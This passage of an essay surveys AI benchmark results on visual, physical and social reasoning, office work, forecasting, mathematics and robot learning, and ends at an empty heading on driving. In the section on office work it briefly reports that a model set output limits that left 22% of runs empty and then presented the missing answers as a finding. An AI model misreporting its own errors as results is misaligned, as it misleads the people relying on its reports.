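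### Taking the evidence away

The most direct control is to repeat the test without the picture. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* with 522 questions about photographs and silent video clips. The questions are ones people can answer at a glance, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. The models had to write their own answers, which made guessing harder than in a multiple-choice test. Without the photographs and clips, GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 53.6% to 6.6%, and most of the questions it still got right had only two plausible answers.

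As another control, *ReVSI* took videos of rooms, cut every frame that showed a certain kind of object, and asked how many of those objects there were. The correct answer was always zero, and people always gave it. GPT-5.2 gave it 74% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 62%, and the best of six models trained specially for spatial reasoning 8%. When the whole video was black, GPT-5.2 answered zero 99% of the time, so its mistakes on the edited videos probably came from guessing what that kind of room usually contains.

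Researchers can also pair nearly identical videos with opposite answers, so that a model that misses the difference must get one of them wrong. Meta's public leaderboard, *Physical Reasoning from Video*, includes a test like this, and Meta withholds the answers to parts of two other tests to prevent leaks. The most demanding control is to animate a world with different laws of physics, where a model that relies on memorized knowledge will give the wrong answer.

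### Everyday physics in words

Some tests of physical reasoning use only text. SimpleBench has more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, many with a trick in them. In one sample question, a woman adds ice cubes to a frying pan, minute by minute, while an egg is frying in it. The question asks how many whole cubes are in the pan at the end. The numbers given make it look like an arithmetic problem, but the answer is none, because the cubes have melted.

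SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* reports that people scored 83.7% on the test, while the best model when it was released, OpenAI's o1-preview, scored 41.7%. Gemini 3 Pro later reached 76.4%, and by mid-2026 SimpleBench listed Claude Fable at 81.9%. The human figure comes from only nine people, so the remaining difference of 1.8 points means very little, and the gap on this test has in effect closed.

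Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* notes that the questions were meant to be hard for the models of the time and easy for people, which makes Claude Fable's result more impressive. That result doesn't show that text was sufficient, though, because the model also trained on images. Text-only models from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored lower, but their results are easier to interpret. DeepSeek V3 scored 18.9%. DeepSeek R1, which the company made by further training the same base model in reasoning, scored 30.9%, and a later version of R1 scored 40.8%. So a text-only model can get much better at everyday questions without any new kind of sensory data. Whether one could reach 80% is unknown.

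### Impossible events in video

Psychologists test what babies know about objects by showing them impossible events and measuring whether they look longer. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) describes how researchers have adapted this method for machines. In *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), a silver ball rolls down a path in a realistic computer animation. In one video a brick stands in the way and the ball changes course. In another the ball carries on as if the brick were not there. Two more videos show the same movements without the brick, which makes the possible movement impossible and the impossible one possible. A model therefore can't succeed by learning that one kind of movement is always wrong.

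In a test by Bordes and colleagues, the majority verdict of three human viewers was correct for 96.4% of the videos. The best multimodal language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 55.6%, where guessing would give 50%, and models trained to predict video did little better. The models' scores overstate their ability, because Bordes and colleagues ran each model many times with different settings and reported its best result.

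The cause may lie in how these models connect pictures to words. *Pixels to Principles* (2025) ran a similar test and also asked the models to describe the videos. Their descriptions often left out objects or included things that weren't there. A model that hasn't detected the brick can't identify the ball passing through it as impossible, even if it has learned that bricks are solid.

Newer models still make mistakes of this kind. *PhyGround* (2026) asked people and models to rate the physics in computer-generated videos from 1 to 5. In one video, two steel balls collided and came to rest. People rated the collision 4.7, while Gemini 3.1 Pro rated it 1 on the grounds that it violated the conservation of momentum. In another, people rated a frisbee's fall 1.0 for realism, while Gemini rated it 5. In both cases Gemini could state the relevant physics but still misjudged the event. These examples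 were chosen to illustrate errors, so they don't show how common such errors are.

### Distances and layouts in rooms

In VSI-Bench, a model answers questions about the layout of a home or office from a video filmed while walking through it. A typical question is whether someone standing by the stove and facing the sofa would have the door to their left, to their right or behind them. Other questions require estimating a distance or a size, and close answers earn partial credit. If a table is 4 meters from a window, an answer of 4.5 meters earns 80% of the credit.

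When the test came out, people scored about 79% on a sample of the questions. *On the Generalization Capacities of MLLMs for Spatial Intelligence* (2026) lists GPT-4o at 34.0%, Gemini 1.5 Pro at 45.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 52.7%. Distance questions were a particular weakness, and GPT-4o scored only 5.3% on them. In *Video as the Language of Embodied Intelligence*, Chen (2025) still described distance estimation as a basic task that multimodal models often fail. GPT-5 scored 36.6% on the distance questions, and the open model Qwen3-VL-32B later scored 57.0%.

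In September 2026, *SpatialSpeak* (2026) reported 73.0%, apparently close to the human level, for a small model specially trained in spatial reasoning. *ReVSI* gives good reasons to be cautious about such scores. It relabeled the rooms by hand, removed questions about objects that didn't appear in the frames selected for the model, and made the answers harder to guess. Cambrian-S, an earlier specially trained model, scored 67.5% on VSI-Bench but 49.1% on the new version. Most such models had been trained on data produced in the same way as VSI-Bench, including its errors.

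Gemini 3 Pro kept its score, with 60.5% on the old test and 60.9% on the new one. Always choosing the most common answer would earn 31.4%. The details are more informative than the average:

| ReVSI question | Most common answer | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| How large is this object? | 17.4% | 73.9% | 79.3% |
| How far apart are these objects? | 40.1% | 41.5% | 54.7% |
| Which object is nearest or farthest? | 25.8% | 48.4% | 68.1% |
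| In which direction is it? | 31.9% | 34.9% | 56.0% |

Both models did best on the size of objects, where general knowledge helps most. A model can learn the rough height of a refrigerator from text, for example. The open model InternVL3.5-38B scored 70.2% on a set of size questions with the real videos and 48.6% when every frame was black. Directions depend on where things are in a particular room, which a model cannot learn from reading, and GPT-5.2 scored barely higher on them than it would have by always giving the most common answer.

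Reported scores on the new test had barely changed by October 2026. *From Reasoning Failures to Composable Video Spatial Intelligence* (2026) raised an open model's score from 55.9% to 60.2% without further training, just below Gemini 3 Pro's. But Gemini 3 Pro dates from 2025, so the newest commercial models may well do better.

### When the familiar physics is wrong

People can usually adjust when objects behave in unfamiliar ways, as when they first walk on ice. *InPhyRe Discovers* (Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) tests whether models can do the same. Its animations show colored cubes, cylinders and spheres colliding under altered physical laws. Under one law, a moving object hits an identical one at rest and continues at full speed instead of giving up its momentum. Under another, red objects pass through the others. A model is given a few example collisions, each with a question and its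 answer, and then must choose the outcome of a new scene from four options, given only the opening frame.

Even on normal physics, the 13 open models scored above 80% in only 6 of 39 combinations of model and scenario when given no examples. They often stated the right law, such as the conservation of energy in an elastic collision, but then failed to apply it. Giving them three examples improved scores a lot, and several models came close to 100%.

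Examples helped less under the altered laws. Most models did worse than in the matching normal scenarios, though the results varied widely. Gemini 2 Flash, which saw two examples instead of three, scored 98.2% in a world where objects speed up along a wall after hitting it. It scored 10.7% in the world where red objects pass through others, compared with about 92% under normal physics. The examples for the red-object world included both red and ordinary objects, so the model had to work out which law applied to which object and could not just copy their answers.

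Further experiments suggest that many models were learning from the written answers instead of the videos of altered physics. When Sreekumar and Boddeti removed the answers and kept the videos, nearly all the open models did much worse, and the larger ones declined the most. When they kept the answers but replaced the videos with frames from unrelated videos, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in 87% of cases.

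*QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on more than 3,300 questions that ask for numerical answers about the physics in a video. The models' explanations sounded plausible, but their numbers depended more on memorized knowledge than on the video. Both results count against the idea that adding video to a language model is enough for it to learn from what it sees. But a better-designed model might not have the same problem, and the models Sreekumar and Boddeti tested are now old.

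### Seeing, knowing and reasoning

The most recent comparison with people is Guo and colleagues' test of judgments made at a glance. They discarded any question that a close-up of the picture would answer immediately, or that needed calculation or expert knowledge. Three reviewers in turn had to approve each question, and only 15% of the original 3,466 were kept. Twenty people answered under the same conditions as the models.

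| Kind of question | People | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened before, what caused it or what comes next | 97.0% | 58.2% | 44.0% | 43.3% |
| Physical and spatial | 94.9% | 53.6% | 44.9% | 37.5% |
| Social | 89.1% | 46.1% | 34.8% | 40.0% |
| Patterns and consequences | 89.2% | 55.6% | 55.6% | 48.4% |
| All questions | 93.1% | 53.6% | 44.6% | 41.6% |

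Scale Labs, which runs the test's leaderboard, has since listed Gemini 4 Argon at 55.4%. That is a statistical tie with GPT-6 Astra.

Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 of GPT-6 Astra's wrong answers by cause. They attributed 53% to perception, where the model misjudged something visible, such as an object's size or the direction it faced. In another 41%, the model failed to infer something the picture didn't show, such as a hidden object or a motive. Only 5% were failures of reasoning from correct facts. In about half of the second group, the model missed a decisive visual cue, which could equally count as a failure of perception. If those errors were counted that way, perception would explain about three quarters of the total. The labels can't be exact, because the answers were only about 30 words long and the researchers had to infer from them what went wrong.

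For physical questions, the main problem was judging size and depth. Misjudged size or fit caused 62% of the errors about whether an action was possible and 56% of those about whether something was within reach. Thinking for longer didn't improve GPT-6 Astra's answers about reach. It scored between 22% and 26% at every level of effort, as one would expect if it had misjudged the scene before it began to reason.

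A cleaner way to separate seeing from reasoning is to give the model a correct description of the scene. *RieMind* (2026) did this for VSI-Bench by replacing each video with a map of the room's objects, based on human-checked measurements. A model that knows the coordinates of the sofa and the door needs only arithmetic to find the distance between them, so the difficulty of the original question must lie mostly in getting the coordinates from the video. *SeePhys Pro* applies the same principle to physics problems, with four versions of each that gradually move information from the text into the diagram.

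SimpleBench and Guo and colleagues' test allow a rougher version of this comparison. The best models do almost as well as people on SimpleBench, which describes each situation in a few sentences. On Guo and colleagues' test, where models have to see the situation, they get little more than half as many questions right as people do. The two tests use different questions, so the size of the difference isn't reliable, but its direction agrees with the error labels. A lack of everyday physical knowledge does not seem to be what limits these models.

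This makes the failures poor evidence for the claim about text alone, but better evidence for the claim about text, images and code. Models trained on enormous numbers of pictures still can't judge whether a car will fit into a space. The people who took the test saw the same flat pictures and had no trouble, presumably because they had spent years moving around in three dimensions. It's less clear whether the models need that kind of experience or a better way of learning from the pictures they already have.

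### What writing records about people

Text should be a better source for social reasoning than for physical reasoning, because much of social life consists of words. Text can contain an actual promise or insult, but only a description of a falling plate. Writers also record motives and feelings that a camera cannot capture. A novel may spend a page on why a character lied, and people who ask strangers for advice explain what they wanted, what they feared and what happened afterward. People rarely write at that length about physical tasks such as carrying a stack of plates.

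A transcript of a conversation usually leaves out tone, pauses and glances. "Fine" can mean agreement or fury, depending on the speaker's tone and how long they waited before saying it. A glance between two people at a meeting may show who really makes the decisions. What people leave unsaid can also be important, as when everyone at the table avoids mentioning a friend. Writers describe such things when they matter to a story, so a model can learn what a long pause tends to mean, but in a live conversation it would still have to detect the pause. Blind adults have the same difficulty with visual signals.

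### Mistaken beliefs and survey answers

In *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), Michal Kosinski gave 11 language models 40 written problems about mistaken beliefs, much like the thermos-cup task that blind children took. In a typical story, someone reads the label "chocolate" on a bag of popcorn without looking inside, and the model has to predict what that person thinks is in the bag. A model got credit for a problem only if it answered correctly on all eight versions of the story, including ones where the person's belief was true and ones where the popcorn and chocolate were swapped. GPT-4 solved 75% of the problems, about the same as six-year-old children in earlier studies.

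Small changes to the story could undo this ability in models of that period. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so that anyone could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 still answered that the person would believe the label, apparently because it had learned how such stories usually go. The text said the bag was transparent, so a lack of vision doesn't explain the mistake, though someone who has looked through a plastic bag would be less likely to make it.

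*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested separately whether models can infer what a person believes and whether they can use that to predict what the person will do. In one story, a shopper picks up a sealed can of potato chips without knowing that the chips are moldy. GPT-4o nearly always identified that people in such stories didn't know about the problem. But it correctly predicted what they would do next only about half the time, often predicting that they would act on something they couldn't have known. The model had the facts and had correctly identified the person's beliefs, so the missing step was reasoning from them.

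These studies are too old to show what current models can do. SimpleBench is newer and includes social questions with similar tricks. The rise in the overall score from 41.7% to 81.9% suggests that models have become much harder to mislead, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement was on the social questions.

Predicting the results of experiments is a stricter test in one respect, because the answers come from what people did rather than what a test writer expected them to do. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Luke Hewitt and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments with about 105,000 American participants. Each experiment measured how a message or a change of wording affected people's answers. The researchers had GPT-4 answer in the role of many different imagined participants, averaged the answers for each version of the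 survey, and compared the differences between versions with those in the real experiments. The correlation was 0.85 overall and 0.90 for studies that were unpublished when GPT-4 was trained, whose results the model could not have memorized.

This is strong evidence that training mostly on text can teach a model how groups of people respond to words. The test favors text, since the participants read the survey and answered it in writing. Average responses are also easier to predict than individual ones. A model could correctly predict that an appeal to fairness moves average opinion by a few points without being able to predict how a particular person will respond to it.

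### People on video and in conversation

When models have to watch people, social reasoning is usually their weakest area. In Guo and colleagues' test, 21 of 25 models scored lowest on the social questions, with an average of 24.4%, compared with 34.1% on the others. In one question, the model sees a clip of someone who runs after a bus and then stops, and has to work out why. GPT-6 Astra answered only 4.8% of the social questions correctly without the pictures and clips, so general knowledge of how people behave wasn't enough.

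As with physical questions, most of the models' errors on social questions came from failing to notice or identify what was there, rather than from misunderstanding people's motives. On questions about beliefs and intentions, 39% of the errors came from missing a decisive cue, 22% from misidentifying a person or object, and 23% from misreading an intention. On questions about roles and authority, missed cues and misidentifications caused 76% of the errors, and misread intentions caused 11%.

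Reasoning may still matter more here than for questions about reach. Letting GPT-6 Astra think longer raised its score on beliefs and intentions from 31% to 45%, and on roles and norms from 31% to 47%. However, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did not improve with more thinking, so the effect may be specific to GPT-6 Astra.

The correct answers in these tests are the ones the reviewers agreed on, which aren't necessarily what the person in the clip was thinking. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that people from other cultures might read some scenes differently. This can hardly explain the models' 43-point gap, though it would be a serious problem if they were only a few points behind.

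The clips are also silent, so the test leaves out tone of voice and much of the timing of a conversation. Scale Labs lists a separate test of spoken dialogue over several turns. Gemini 3.8 Flash, replying in text, has the best score at 60.4%. Among systems that reply in speech, GPT-Realtime-2 leads with 48.5%. The leaderboard includes no human score, and a system can lose points for reasons unrelated to tone, such as forgetting an earlier request. How well models infer unstated meaning is therefore much less certain for speech than for text.

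### How fast the visual gap is narrowing

Since the start of 2025, models have caught up with people on everyday questions in words. They have also improved greatly at estimating distances. They remain far behind at judging scenes they have to see for themselves, especially scenes with people in them, but recent models have improved quickly on these too. Successive versions of two model families show how much they gained on Guo and colleagues' test:

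| Model | All questions | Physical and spatial | Social |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.5% | 26.5% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.5% | 35.0% | 22.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.6% | 44.9% | 34.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.0% | 26.3% | 27.3% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 31.2% | 28.6% | 22.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 46.6% | 45.8% | 36.4% |

Neither company has published enough about its training to show whether these gains came from more visual data, better training methods or larger models.

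Some of the gap also disappears when a model can examine a picture again. Guo and colleagues let several models inspect the pictures with software tools, for example by enlarging part of one. On a subset of 388 questions, Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 41.2% to 57.7% and gained 22 points on the social questions. GPT-6 Astra reached 59.3%, the highest score on that subset. If a second look at the same picture is enough to correct an answer, the model already had the knowledge it needed.

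GPT-6 Astra also scored 17.9 points higher when it received 500 frames of each video instead of 10.

Models often assume that two things that overlap in a picture are also next to each other in space, as if a person standing in front of a distant tower were touching it. A closer look barely reduced these errors, since enlarging part of a flat picture adds no information about depth. The tools reduced total errors across four setups from 944 to 759, but errors of this kind only fell from 102 to 101.

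## Results in office work, mathematics, robotics and driving

Whether AI can do human-level work depends on the kind of work. Misjudging depth in a picture is a serious fault in a robot or a car, but it hardly matters in accounting. The simplest test is whether an employer or customer would accept the result. None of the leading systems is text-only, so their success at this work, like their benchmark scores, can't prove that text is enough.

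### Office and freelance work

In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, in areas such as graphic design, short research reports and experiment planning. Each model had about as much background information as a new employee, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt with no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

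*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch expects its employees to meet all of them, and it would have rejected each of these pieces of work or sent it back for changes. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models Epoch tested in November, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the employee standard either.

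The 65% is not the share of Epoch's work that AI can do, because the test left out a basic chart-making task. Epoch had removed that task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

The Remote Labor Index is a broader test, consisting of 240 freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects total over 6,000 hours of work worth more than $140,000, or about 25 hours and $580 each. Human evaluators compare each AI's work with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects in which they judge the AI's work at least as good.

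The best rate was 2.5% when the index came out in 2025. By July 2026, less than a year later, Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of the projects, or about 38 of 240, a sixfold rise, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%.

Agents' Last Exam, a test from the University of California, Berkeley, has over 1,500 expert-written tasks from 55 occupations, including marine engineering and farming. According to a Taiwanese news report, *AI模型職場任務實測失靈 頂尖技術通過率僅24%* (林, 2026), GPT-5.5 had the best pass rate in July 2026, at 24%, and every system scored zero on the hardest tasks. Fable 5 did about as well as GPT-5.5 on this exam, even though it had completed two and a half times as many freelance projects. Measured performance therefore depends a great deal on which jobs the testers choose.

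*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests should concentrate on the fields where the best models are worth their price. Its 206 tasks therefore cover 11 fields, such as chip design, finance and law, and leave out government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra came first in November, despite doing badly at software engineering. A ranking like this may help a buyer, but it is a poor measure of how much ordinary work AI can do.

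### Which jobs fail, and why

Some of the failures are visual. One freelance client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture, but it had used an image generator, and the 3D model the picture should have been based on was malformed. Fable 5's design for an engagement ring looked much better than earlier attempts, but on close inspection the prongs holding the stone were crude.

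The Center for AI Safety also built an automated judge, which would have accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. The center says that judging such work requires opening the files in professional software and inspecting them as a client would, and that current models are weak at operating that software. They are improving, however. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, taking roughly 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took roughly 75 minutes.

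It is less clear that models fail because they can't sustain long tasks. The Berkeley researchers list long, reliable execution among the abilities that the hardest tasks require and models lack. But on the Remote Labor Index, models did not succeed less often on projects that had taken professionals longer. They finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, yet they could not transcribe music or test a real-time video game, which a skilled person can do quickly.

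Results from games support the same conclusion. In Slay the Spire, a strategy game about building a deck of cards, a player must make a long series of connected decisions. Mantell and Stewart report that within six months the best models went from struggling to beat it to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty. GPT-6 Astra won 98% at that difficulty but only 17% at the hardest, where top human players win an estimated 85%. A model that wins nearly every easy game can keep playing long enough to finish a hard one, so it presumably loses because its decisions aren't good enough.

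Poor judgment also explains many of the failures at Epoch. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of other models' output that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's style to follow when it designed a graphic, but it produced a chart too crowded to read easily.

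*DAYJOB* (2026), from the data company Surge AI, gives an example from tax work. A client who had moved out of her condo in August 2024 asked whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. The AI agent correctly answered that either date would let her claim a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. But it did not mention that she would lose the tax break if the sale slipped past about the end of August 2027. A good accountant would have mentioned the deadline, because clients often don't know what to ask and sales can fall through. Video would not have helped the agent, since the rule and the dates were all in writing.

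That is partly a social failure, since it comes from not thinking about the client's position. Otherwise these tests reveal little about social ability, because the model receives a brief and delivers a file without ever having to calm an angry customer or notice that a manager has lost interest. Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, called Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" a general intelligence. But in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines the term as matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He notes that this leaves out dealing with the physical world and other people, and therefore most actual jobs.

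### Forecasting

Unlike office tasks, forecasting tests practical reasoning on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots, which are programs built on language models. The table shows the professionals' average lead in points per question, as reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

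| Season | Professionals' lead | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | No |

The latest lead is tiny compared with the variation between questions. If the two teams were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 94% of the time. But the best individuals are still human. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer, and a team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind.

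The Forecasting Research Institute compares models with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* acknowledges that the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on statistical extrapolation. Good Judgment, which sells the superforecasters' services, rejects the conclusion that parity is likely. Its *Not So Fast* argues that an AI's forecasts, if anchored to market prices, will move whenever the market does, while good forecasters know when to ignore a swing. It also cites Metaculus as reporting that Metaculus's professionals led by "a large margin" in every season, but the 2026 results no longer support that claim.

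The Metaculus result is more convincing because both teams answered the same questions at about the same time. Both people and bots get most of the relevant evidence in writing, from news reports, statistics and records of similar cases. The near tie is therefore good evidence that a model trained mostly on text can reason about public events roughly as well as a skilled person who reads the same material, but it isn't evidence about how well the model reasons about physical events, such as a plate falling.

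### Mathematics and the leap to new physics

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks that scientific discovery needs abduction, the invention of a new hypothesis that would explain the facts, and that language models lack it. He grants that AI has mastered induction, which is finding patterns in data, and is quickly mastering deduction. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, starts from a letter in which Albert Einstein described discovery as a cycle. A scientist begins with sensory experience, jumps by intuition to a set of axioms, and then deduces consequences to check against experience.

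Zahavy's main example is general relativity. There was very little data that Newton's theory explained badly, yet Einstein should have needed a lot of it if discovery were a matter of compressing data. Einstein started instead by imagining someone in free fall, who would not feel their own weight, and concluded that gravity and acceleration must be closely related. Zahavy argues that a machine would need a comparable physical intuition, which it might get from experience in a simulated world. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* states this proposal in its title.

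A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, followed in November 2026. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the points where a certain function equals zero. Those points determine how regularly prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. In the same month, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced that the new model had solved two open problems in black hole physics and had taken 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check.

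No text contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so a system that learned largely from text can help find things nobody had written. This rules out the view that such systems only rearrange what people already know. It also makes Zahavy's division between deduction and invention seem less clear-cut, since proving a famous conjecture usually requires both new concepts and long chains of logic.

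This doesn't refute Zahavy, though. A mathematician works from axioms that others have already accepted, and a computer can check each step. Research on black holes is closer to his example, but it mostly uses Einstein's equations. A clear counterexample would be an AI that proposed new physical laws which later experiments confirmed. The results are also weak evidence about whether AI can reason about objects in a kitchen. LeCun exempts mathematics from his claim about text, and facts about physical objects don't follow from mathematical results.

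Zahavy's positive proposal is also open to doubt. Millions of people had felt themselves fall before Einstein, so a lack of that experience can't be what held them back. A few written sentences can convey the thought experiment to someone who has never heard of it. And a simulator calculates only what its programmers put in. In one built on Newton's laws, a learner could notice that all objects fall at the same rate, which was Einstein's clue. But light passing a simulated star would not bend as it does in reality, so the learner would need evidence from outside the simulation to test its new theory.

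Engineering comes closer to a physical test, because a circuit has to work however much its designer has read. Anthropic also reports that the model designed three working electronic devices from scratch. But textbooks and data sheets describe electronic components far more exactly than anyone has described how to carry plates.

### How a robot turns words into movements

Most attempts to give robots general abilities now use a vision-language-action model, a robot controller built on a model pretrained on images and text. Google DeepMind introduced the term in 2023 with its RT-2 system. When someone asks the robot to put a plate in the sink, a vision encoder converts the camera image into tokens. The pretrained network takes these tokens and the request and predicts the next tokens, as it would when writing a caption. In RT-2, the predicted tokens represent a movement.

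Eight whole numbers describe each movement. The first indicates whether the task is over, the next three give the change in the hand's position, three more give its rotation, and the last sets how far the gripper opens. The last seven each range from 0 to 255. If the hand could move up to 10 centimeters either way along a line, one step on this scale would be about 0.8 millimeters. The robot makes the movement, takes a new picture and repeats the cycle, one to three times a second in the largest version.

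To train the model, people first operate robots by remote control while a computer records the pictures and movements. Training then uses almost the same loss as text prediction:

loss = −ln p(operator's movement | picture, instruction)

Three movements a second is too slow for folding a shirt. π0, a 2024 model from the company Physical Intelligence, instead produces 50 movements at a time. A small additional network starts from random numbers and removes the noise in several steps, much as an image generator does, until the numbers form a smooth series of movements. For a robot that moves 50 times a second, the series lasts one second.

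Pretraining on images and text makes these models much better at handling unfamiliar objects and surroundings. In Google DeepMind's tests with objects, backgrounds and rooms that were missing from the robot recordings, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time and its predecessor 32%. A smaller version of RT-2, with 5 billion parameters, succeeded in 9% of these tests when trained from random weights and 42% when trained from a pretrained model.

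RT-2 could also follow instructions that needed general knowledge. When asked to pick up the extinct animal, it chose a toy dinosaur, though the robot recordings never mentioned extinction. But Google DeepMind found that pretraining had not given the robot any new movements, and that it could only apply the skills in its recordings to new things. This agrees with Hassabis's remark that people seldom write down the details of movement. Because the pretraining data included pictures, the tests don't show how much of the benefit came from text.

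### How much robot data there is

Robot data is slow to collect because each hour of it usually takes an hour of someone's work. Open X-Embodiment, a collection that 21 institutions pooled in 2023, holds about a million recordings of robots doing short tasks. Physical Intelligence trained its model π0 on about 10,000 hours of robot data. In November 2025, Generalist AI announced its GEN-0 model, trained on 270,000 hours of people and machines handling objects, and said it was adding 10,000 hours a week.

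By LeCun's figures, reading the text in a language model's training set would take about 1.3 billion hours, nearly 5,000 times the length of Generalist AI's recordings. Recording 10,000 hours a week, the company would need about 2,500 years to match that. Yet its recordings are already 17 times as long as the time a four-year-old has been awake, and a four-year-old can clear a table. An hour of repeated demonstrations surely contains less variety than an hour of a child's life, but the comparison suggests that robots need better data or better learning as well as more hours.

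Generalist AI found that its robot models' error in predicting the next movement fell along a smooth curve as the training data grew, as it does for language models. Its smallest models stopped improving when given more data, while those with at least 7 billion parameters kept improving. Prediction error is an imperfect measure of whether a robot can complete a task, because a robot can match the operator's movements closely and still drop a plate at the end.

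Physical Intelligence trained its 2025 model π0.5 on about 400 hours of data from mobile robots tidying roughly 100 homes, along with recordings of other robots and pictures and text from the web. Versions trained in more homes did better in new ones. With about 100 homes, the model did nearly as well as one that had trained in the test homes. Removing the web data hurt performance most when the robot had to deal with unfamiliar kinds of objects.

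### Learning from video of people

Video of people could relieve the shortage, but it doesn't record which muscles moved or how hard a hand squeezed. One solution is to track the hands in the video and treat their positions as a robot's movements. *EgoScale* (2026), an NVIDIA-led study, did this with more than 20,000 hours of video from head-mounted cameras. Each doubling of the amount of video reduced the prediction error by about the same amount. Pretraining on the video raised a robot hand's average success rate by 54% compared with the same model without pretraining.

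Physical Intelligence reported in December 2025 that video of people did little to help a model trained on only a few kinds of robot data. Once the model had trained on enough different robots, scenes and tasks, the same video nearly doubled its performance in situations that appeared only in the video, apparently because it had learned to treat a human hand as another kind of robot.

V-JEPA 2, the video model from LeCun's former group at Meta, needed even less robot data. After training it on a million hours of ordinary video, the researchers added 62 hours of robot recordings with no description of the tasks. To have the robot move a cup, they give the system a picture of the cup in the right place. The system predicts the results of various movements, makes the most promising one and plans again. In laboratories it had not trained in, it picked up and placed new objects in 65% to 80% of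 attempts.

This supports LeCun's position better than his byte count does, because the model learned from watching how things move, without language, and needed very little practice with a robot. But picking up a cup is one of the simplest robot tasks, and a vision-language-action model can do it from a spoken request, without being given a picture of the result.

### Success in unfamiliar homes

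Robots have done fairly well at single actions in homes they had not seen before. OK-Robot, a 2024 system that combined existing image and language models with standard programs for moving and gripping, picked things up and put them where people asked in 58.5% of attempts across ten homes. It succeeded about 82% of the time in tidier rooms. Later that year, the *Robot Utility Models* project trained a separate model for each of five actions, such as opening a drawer or picking up a napkin, using about a thousand demonstrations of each. The models had an average success rate of 74% on the first attempt in new places. The rate rose to 90% when a multimodal language model checked the result and had the robot try again after a failure.

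A chore is a series of such actions. If each of ten steps succeeds 90% of the time and any failure ruins the job, the chance of finishing is:

0.9¹⁰ = 0.35

To finish nine times out of ten, the robot would have to get each step right 99% of the time. Long chores are therefore much harder. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, robots in simulated homes had to complete 50 household activities, with 200 demonstrations of each to learn from. The winning entry scored 26%, including partial credit for unfinished activities.

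Practice may improve reliability more than further demonstrations, because an expert operator seldom shows a robot how to recover from its own mistakes. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence let its π*0.6 model practice, corrected it when it went wrong, and trained it to favor the actions that had led to success. This more than doubled the work the robot finished per hour on the hardest tasks, and one robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours. General-purpose models are also becoming more useful in robotics, and Anthropic lists "substantial progress on robotics evaluations" among the achievements of Claude Fable 5.2. The evidence now partly supports Finn, who blames the shortage of data, over LeCun, who blames the AI's limited intelligence. Robots improved when they got more varied data, though some of the most useful data came from their own mistakes, which video archives don't contain.

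### Learning to drive

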